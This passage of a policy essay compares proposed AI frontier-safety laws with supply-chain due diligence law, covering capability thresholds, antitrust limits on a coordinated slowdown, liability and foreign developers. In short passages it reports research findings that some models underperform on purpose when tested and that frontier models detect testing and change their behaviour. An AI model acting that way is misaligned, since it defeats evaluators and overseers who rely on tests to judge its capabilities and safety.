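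The election results do not commit Congress to passing a law on frontier safety. The law firm WilmerHale reports in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Congress could pass several AI laws on those issues without requiring audits of frontier models. Any law would also need either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. Trump has preferred self-policing, but Swenson reports that he is open to more guardrails.

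### Why developers might want a law

Some developers have begun to ask for common limits. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on how far their models may exceed human ability, and raise the limit in stages. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each stage.

Such an agreement needs a way to measure ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability p to each word (or part of a word) that actually comes next:

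perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model that gives each a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. An agreement could, for example, forbid a developer from training any model to the point where its perplexity on a fixed test passage falls below 4 until the developer had shown that its safeguards were good enough.

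Perplexity is simple to calculate and gives a single number. But Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. For instance, a developer might make its model slightly worse at predicting the test passage without weakening its other abilities. Kaplan also warned that a limit on perplexity would encourage developers to shift towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks and can make it more capable without improving its predictions. Still, he published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on the problem, so the two companies disagree more about which measure to use than about whether one is needed.

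AI companies also have a legal reason to prefer a statute to a private deal. In September, chatbot subscribers in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, alleging that the companies illegally restrained competition by publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. The subscribers may well lose, since supporting a slowdown in public is not obviously an agreement. But a detailed private deal on limits would be easier to challenge in court. A statute would remove the need for such a deal and would also bind a competitor that refused to join one.

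A due diligence law costs the leading companies little extra, but a limit on capability stops the leaders first and lets the others catch up. That makes the proposal from OpenAI, one of the leaders, harder to dismiss as self-serving. The requirement to show adequate safeguards could still favor the leaders, since a smaller developer may struggle to afford them. As with Britain's reporting law, much depends on who writes the details.

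### A German-style trigger for AI

None of these pressures amounts to a legislative trigger like Germany's. The trigger in the right-hand column below is hypothetical, and no government has proposed it.

| Part | Germany | Illustration for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | 7,396 companies with more than 500 employees | Every developer above California's thresholds for computing power and revenue, assumed here to be twelve |
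| Elements tested | Five parts of due diligence | Secure model weights and other minimum safeguards; a yearly outside audit of whether they are adequate; government testing before release; fixed conditions for halting development |
| Assessor | A consortium that reviewed questionnaires | A team that the government appoints and pays, with access to staff, records and systems |
| Threshold | Half of the companies pass every element | All of the companies pass every element |
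| Date | 2020 | 31 December 2027 |
| Consequence | "Appropriate" legislation | A law that the legislature has already passed takes effect |

Suppose that on the last day of 2027 eleven companies pass and one fails because it has no fixed conditions for halting development. The law would then bind all twelve from 1 January 2028. The eleven would have little more to do, but they could no longer withdraw their promises. Before the deadline, they would have a reason to press the twelfth to comply.

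Passing the law in advance avoids the German coalition's main mistake of leaving the content of its own law open to later bargaining. Under the AI trigger, legislators would set the fines and define the right to compensation before anyone knew which companies would fail to keep their pledges.

The assessment would also be more reliable than the German survey. Most of the German companies did not answer, and nobody visited those that did. With twelve AI companies, an assessor could inspect every one, and refusing access could count as failing.

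Published figures give a rough idea of how developers would do. They come from documents published up to 2025, so some companies may have improved since. The studies also did not cover exactly the same companies.

| Possible test | Companies that met it | Would half have been enough? | Did all pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework sets conditions for halting a release | 9 of 12 | Yes | No |
| The framework sets conditions for halting development | 8 of 12 | Yes | No |
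| Public documents show at least one promised measure to protect model weights | 5 of 16 | No | No |
| The framework meets at least half of SaferAI's weighted criteria | 0 of 12 | No | No |

If half of developers had to pass, they would have avoided a law on the first two tests and triggered one on the last two. The choice of test would have largely determined the result, which is why the German ministries fought so hard over their questionnaire. This choice matters less if all developers must pass, since they would have missed that target on every test.

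### Why half is the wrong threshold for a dozen companies

If half of the 7,396 German companies check their suppliers properly, many workers are safer whatever the other half do. With AI, however, one developer's failure can hurt people who have nothing to do with that developer, and a thief who wants a powerful model needs to find only one company with poor security.

Suppose a determined thief has a 10% chance each year of stealing a model from any badly protected developer, and no chance against a well-protected one. If all twelve are badly protected and the attempts are independent, the chance that the thief gets at least one model is:

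1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%

If six of the twelve companies improve, the chance is still 1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%, so getting half of them to comply removes only about a third of the risk. If eleven improve, the chance falls to 10%.

A count of companies also ignores how much they differ. The six that pass could be the six with the weakest models, so a score of 50% would not show whether the companies with the most dangerous models pass. With so few companies, each one counts for more than eight percentage points, so a merger like SpaceX's takeover of xAI could decide whether a law takes effect.

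If every company must meet the target to avoid the law, a single developer could trigger it on purpose, perhaps because it expects to cope with the new duties better than its competitors. Judging by the published figures, the companies would also very likely miss the target, so the trigger would in effect be a law with a delayed start. A legislature that is confident about what the law should require might as well pass it without conditions. A trigger makes more sense if legislators want companies to try out the measures first, or if it is the most that a reluctant majority will accept.

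### The case against an early trigger

A legislature that enacts the consequence in advance must decide now what companies will have to do in 2028. Wildeford argues that good rules are hard to write before a harm has happened, and that methods for preventing harm from AI are still at an early stage. He thinks companies should first adopt a practice voluntarily and show that it works, so legislators have evidence that it won't backfire. As a warning, he cites America's environmental review law, whose full assessments can take more than four years and have delayed clean energy projects.

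Kaplan published his objections to perplexity as a measure four days after Altman and Brockman proposed it. If a legislature had written it into law that week, developers would have had a legal incentive to make models more capable in ways the law did not count. A fixed test can also discourage work on better ones, because companies will spend their money on the test that decides whether they face new duties.

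But delay also has drawbacks. German business associations used the survey as a reason to wait, and AI developers could do the same until the end of 2027. Wildeford himself doubts that the usual route from voluntary practice to law is fast enough. Airlines had decades to develop safety standards before governments required them, whereas AI models improve greatly within a year or two.

The objection about immature methods also applies much more to some promises than to others. Companies in many industries already protect valuable secrets and hire outside auditors, so a law could require both now and let a regulator update the technical standards. A law could also require developers to give government testers access to a model before release, even if nobody agrees on what score is dangerous. A promise to halt development is harder to make binding because someone has to decide which test result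 means stop, and Anthropic found that its own tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Legislators could start by requiring each developer to set its own stopping conditions and get a regulator's approval before loosening them. Under that rule, Anthropic would have needed approval in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause.

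## Where does the comparison with supply-chain law fail?

Supply-chain law is an imperfect guide to AI because frontier models change faster than supply chains, their dangers are harder to measure, and antitrust law may stop their developers from agreeing to slow down. Most of these differences affect what a binding law should contain more than whether one is needed, and a few make AI easier to regulate.

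### Eighteen years against a few months

AI changes much faster than supply-chain law developed. The UN endorsed the Guiding Principles in 2011, and companies must comply with the EU's due diligence directive from July 2029, 18 years later. France took about four years to pass a statute after the Rana Plaza collapse. AI developers release new models every few months. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei points out that AI models could hardly program four years earlier but now produce most of the leading developers' code.

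A law that is slow to pass can be out of date by the time it takes effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of rules that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers can now also improve results by letting a model compute for longer before it answers. A model below California's threshold could therefore become more capable without crossing it.

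One reply is to regulate how companies manage risk and leave the technical details to standards that are easier to revise. *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* (Allison-Hope, Kelley et al., 2025) recommends roughly this. Four of its five authors worked at Google, which would have to follow such rules. The paper warns that the EU's AI Act may cope badly with generative AI because drafting began before the technology became prominent. But legislators added duties for general-purpose models before they passed the act, so even a slow legislative process can respond to an unexpected development that comes early enough.

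General rules also have a drawback, which is that they can be too vague to enforce with penalties. France's Constitutional Council struck out the fines in the vigilance law for this reason. The EU's combination of a general duty and a detailed code that experts can update is probably the best available compromise. The speed of AI development is a weak reason not to legislate, though it is a good reason not to copy the timetable of supply-chain law.

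### Human rights treaties and capability tests

A French judge deciding whether a company neglected human rights can draw on treaties and decades of rulings about what those rights mean. Allison-Hope and colleagues call this body of law a "credible, robust, and tested taxonomy" of risks. A judge deciding whether a model was too dangerous to release would depend on tests that are only a few years old.

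Bengio and colleagues describe several problems with these tests. Many don't measure the ability they are meant to measure, and in experiments some models have performed below their ability when tested. Models can also score well and still behave badly. In one study, researchers trained language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models.

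These weaknesses make it harder to enforce a limit on danger than a duty to respect workers' rights.

Human rights law can still help. The Guiding Principles rank harms by how many people they affect, how grave they are and how far the victims can recover. A pandemic started with a model's help would rank near the top on all three. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (2025) applies the Guiding Principles to what models produce, and proposes ways to measure the risk in particular uses. So AI regulators don't have to invent a list of the harms that matter, but they lack a reliable way to tell whether a given model would cause them.

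### Harm that is too spread out or too large

The workers dismissed by Yves Rocher's Turkish subsidiary knew who had dismissed them and when. Bengio and colleagues expect many victims of AI to have more trouble working out who is to blame, because responsibility may be split between the developer, the company that built a product on the model, and the user. If criminals use a model to write a million convincing emails, each victim may lose a few hundred euros and never learn which model wrote the message.

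At the other extreme, the damage may exceed anything a company could pay. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is:

0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion a year

But the developer can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only:

0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million a year

The threat of lawsuits gives the company no reason to spend more than $100 million a year on prevention, although spending up to $1 billion could be worthwhile for society. Money also could not make up for the disaster if it killed millions of people. For the worst AI risks, a regulator who can step in before anyone is hurt therefore matters more than civil liability.

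That does not justify leaving civil liability out of AI laws altogether. California's act starts to apply at $1 billion in damage, which a large developer could afford to pay. Many AI injuries are also ordinary ones, with a known victim and a known product. Supply-chain victims' claims often fail too. The KiK claimants lost even though they knew which factory had burned and who its main customer was.

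### Other people's factories and the developer's own model

Due diligence law requires a clothing brand to try to influence a factory that someone else owns. Much of the law's difficulty comes from this separate ownership. Legislators had to decide how far down the supply chain the duty reaches, and claimants have to show that the brand could have changed what the factory owner did. A frontier developer, by contrast, trains and tests its own model and can change it or decline to release it.

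This makes a strict duty fairer for AI than for supply chains. Surya Deva wanted the law to require results, not just effort, where a company causes the harm itself. That condition fits a developer whose agents break into another company's computers better than it fits a brand whose supplier causes harm. Laws on the safety of medicines or aircraft may be a closer model for such cases than due diligence laws.

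The developer has less control once other people use the model. Allison-Hope and colleagues note that a developer knows more about how its system was trained, while a bank that uses the system knows more about what goes in and what comes out. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't take them back. On misuse, the developer is again in something like the brand's position, except that the danger comes from its customers instead of its suppliers.

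AI companies also have ordinary suppliers, including the firms whose workers label training data. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025) suggests that the French and German due diligence laws, perhaps with some adaptation, could improve monitoring of these workers' conditions. An AI company could then owe separate duties to these workers and to the people its model might harm.

### Can a few competitors agree to slow down?

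Supply-chain laws deal with hundreds or thousands of companies, but there are only about a dozen frontier AI developers, so one that refuses to hold back can undo much of what the others achieve. Allison-Hope and colleagues compare this to an oil company selling a fossil fuel asset, which moves the risk to the buyer without reducing it. Developers could address this by agreeing on common limits, but American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.

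On 12 September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies that make these products in a federal court in California (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, and argue that slower progress makes a subscription worth less.

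The subscribers accept that a company may slow down on its own and that companies may ask Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They object to companies replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They cite the July statement by AI company employees about competitive pressure as evidence that the coordination began earlier.

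The hardest part of the subscribers' case will be proving that there was an agreement. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that a company doesn't break this part of the law if it acts alone, even when its competitors do the same. Three public replies to an essay are weak evidence of an agreement. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI was soon working on safety steps with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. That may help the subscribers a little, but companies can work together on safety without limiting what any of them sells.

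A more formal arrangement would be riskier. Courts usually treat an agreement to fix prices or limit output as illegal whatever its purpose. They judge most other agreements by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead applies these rules to four ways of pausing development that Alaga and Schuett set out in 2023.

| How developers pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each decides alone, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
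| They sign a contract to pause when any of their models fails a test for dangerous abilities | Considerable. A court could treat the contract as an illegal limit on output. |
| Each signs separately with the same auditor, and pauses when any developer's model fails | Still a risk, but an independent auditor and objective tests would give the developers an argument for having a court weigh the benefits |
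| A law requires them to pause | None from obeying the law |

Clothing brands can agree to demand fire exits and still compete to sell as many shirts as they like, but a joint pause by AI developers limits the product itself. This suggests that the most demanding AI promise may not be able to become binding law in the usual way, in which companies first try out a practice together and legislators then adopt it. Developers might be able to pause together safely only once a law requires it.

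### Should AI companies get an exemption?

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had already secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill at one stage of the 2026 negotiations.

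AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration criticized the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted that companies were sincere in asking for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at once (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

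Critics of the industry were suspicious too. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Hanley and Rao call the request a ruse. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. A slowdown that kept companies in their current positions would therefore benefit Anthropic.

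Competitors have used safety as an excuse to limit competition before. An American engineers' society once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978. An antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the ruling may also prevent courts from weighing AI safety against a loss of competition.

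Most of the experts the Chamber asked opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies, which can tell companies in advance whether they would challenge a plan. One preferred direct regulation of AI, because developers had shown they lacked the incentive to protect the public. Miller, a practising lawyer, also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

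Guidance is probably enough for sharing test methods or accident reports. It is less useful for a joint pause, because private plaintiffs can sue regardless of the agencies' views, as the subscribers did. A statute that set the conditions for a pause would avoid this problem and let elected legislators, rather than the companies that sell AI, decide how fast it should advance.

### What a regulator can find out

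Regulators usually know less than the companies they oversee, but in supply chains outsiders can often gather the missing information themselves. A union can interview workers, and an engineer can measure the columns in a factory. Bengio and colleagues explain why this is harder with AI. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so independent researchers can't repeat the work to check it. Developers also use models internally that are more capable than any the public can test.

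A developer may not fully understand its own model either. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares frontier AI with COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether offenders will commit another crime. COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps the method secret, so a court order to publish it would solve most of the problem. But recent frontier models can detect that someone is testing them and change their behaviour, so even full access to a model's weights and training records may not reveal how it will act later.

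If Rost is right, a duty to disclose will achieve less for frontier AI than for simpler technology. The evidence for a general pattern is limited, since Rost rated six oversight systems without a second rater and acknowledges that the voluntary AI pledges may look weak only because companies designed them that way.

Inspections can mislead in supply chains as well. The Ali Enterprises factory in Karachi had received an international certificate for its working conditions only weeks before the fire. And many questions about an AI developer can be answered without understanding the model. An inspector with access to staff and records can find out whether the company ran the tests it promised, who can copy the weights, and whether managers ignored a warning.

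### Governments as customers and rivals

European governments worried that due diligence would make their companies less competitive, but their national security didn't depend on unsafe clothing factories. AI is different because governments want the most capable models for themselves. In 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Bengio and colleagues note that a government may also hesitate to slow its own developers if it thinks other countries won't slow theirs.

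The most serious obstacle to a binding rule on halting development is probably that no legislature can bind rival countries. A country that stops alone therefore faces the same problem as a company that stops alone. Amodei argues that if careful developers don't build the technology, authoritarian governments may get it first.

The argument applies to some promises more than others. Protecting model weights from theft also keeps them from rival governments, so a state in an AI race has its own reason to require it. Such a state also has reason to require controls that stop AI agents from escaping, because its army needs systems that follow orders.

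A government that buys AI can also set conditions without passing a law. The Guiding Principles already advise states to expect more from companies they own or support, and France and Germany can exclude companies from public contracts over due diligence failures. An AI developer that refused such conditions would lose the government as a customer, but a government eager for the newest model may not insist on them.

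### Can a large market bind foreign developers?

The EU tried to extend due diligence to foreign companies by requiring it of those that do a lot of business in Europe. The AI Act similarly covers any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market. The EU has little choice but to cover foreign developers, since they build most of the leading models. About 65% of the notable AI models of 2024 came from the United States and 24% from China, according to figures that Bengio and colleagues cite.

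The rule works as long as the market is worth more than the cost of complying. If meeting the EU's requirements cost every developer $500 million a year, a company making $3 billion in annual profit there would comply, but one making $100 million would leave or release its model everywhere else first.

In one respect the EU has more influence over AI than over supply chains. A clothing company can keep its best factories for European orders and change nothing elsewhere. A developer usually trains one model for the whole world, so if European law requires it to secure the weights or test the model more carefully, people everywhere benefit. But a developer can apply some safeguards only in Europe, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests.

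The threat of losing market access is a poor defence against the worst dangers, however. It would not deter a developer that sells nothing in Europe, but that developer could still lose control of a model that attacks a European hospital. Bengio and colleagues also warn that companies may move to countries with looser rules. International agreements would reduce this risk, but they take a long time to negotiate and leave countries less free to experiment.

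Foreign governments can also resist. The United States pressed the EU to weaken its due diligence rules, and it has more reason to defend its AI developers, which it regards as a strategic asset. A government with a large market can probably hold the companies that depend on that market to basic safety measures, but it is much less likely to make them stop developing a model that their own government wants.

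### Where AI is the easier case

Frontier AI companies are few enough that a regulator could visit each of them several times a year. They have already written down much of what they promise to do, so a legislature can make those texts binding while it works on a minimum standard for all of them.

Partly for this reason, the first AI statute came quickly. California enacted SB 53 sixteen months after the Seoul summit, and New York and Illinois had followed by July 2026. France passed its due diligence law almost six years after the UN endorsed the Guiding Principles. But the American laws mostly require developers to follow their own frameworks, while the French law created a duty that companies can't rewrite. An AI law with that kind of duty would probably have taken longer.

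Binding law on AI safety may also be politically easier to pass. Unlike most of the workers whom supply-chain laws protect, the victims of an AI disaster could live and vote in the developer's home country. But nobody knows in advance who the victims will be, so AI safety campaigners can't yet bring victims' families to parliament to argue for a law.
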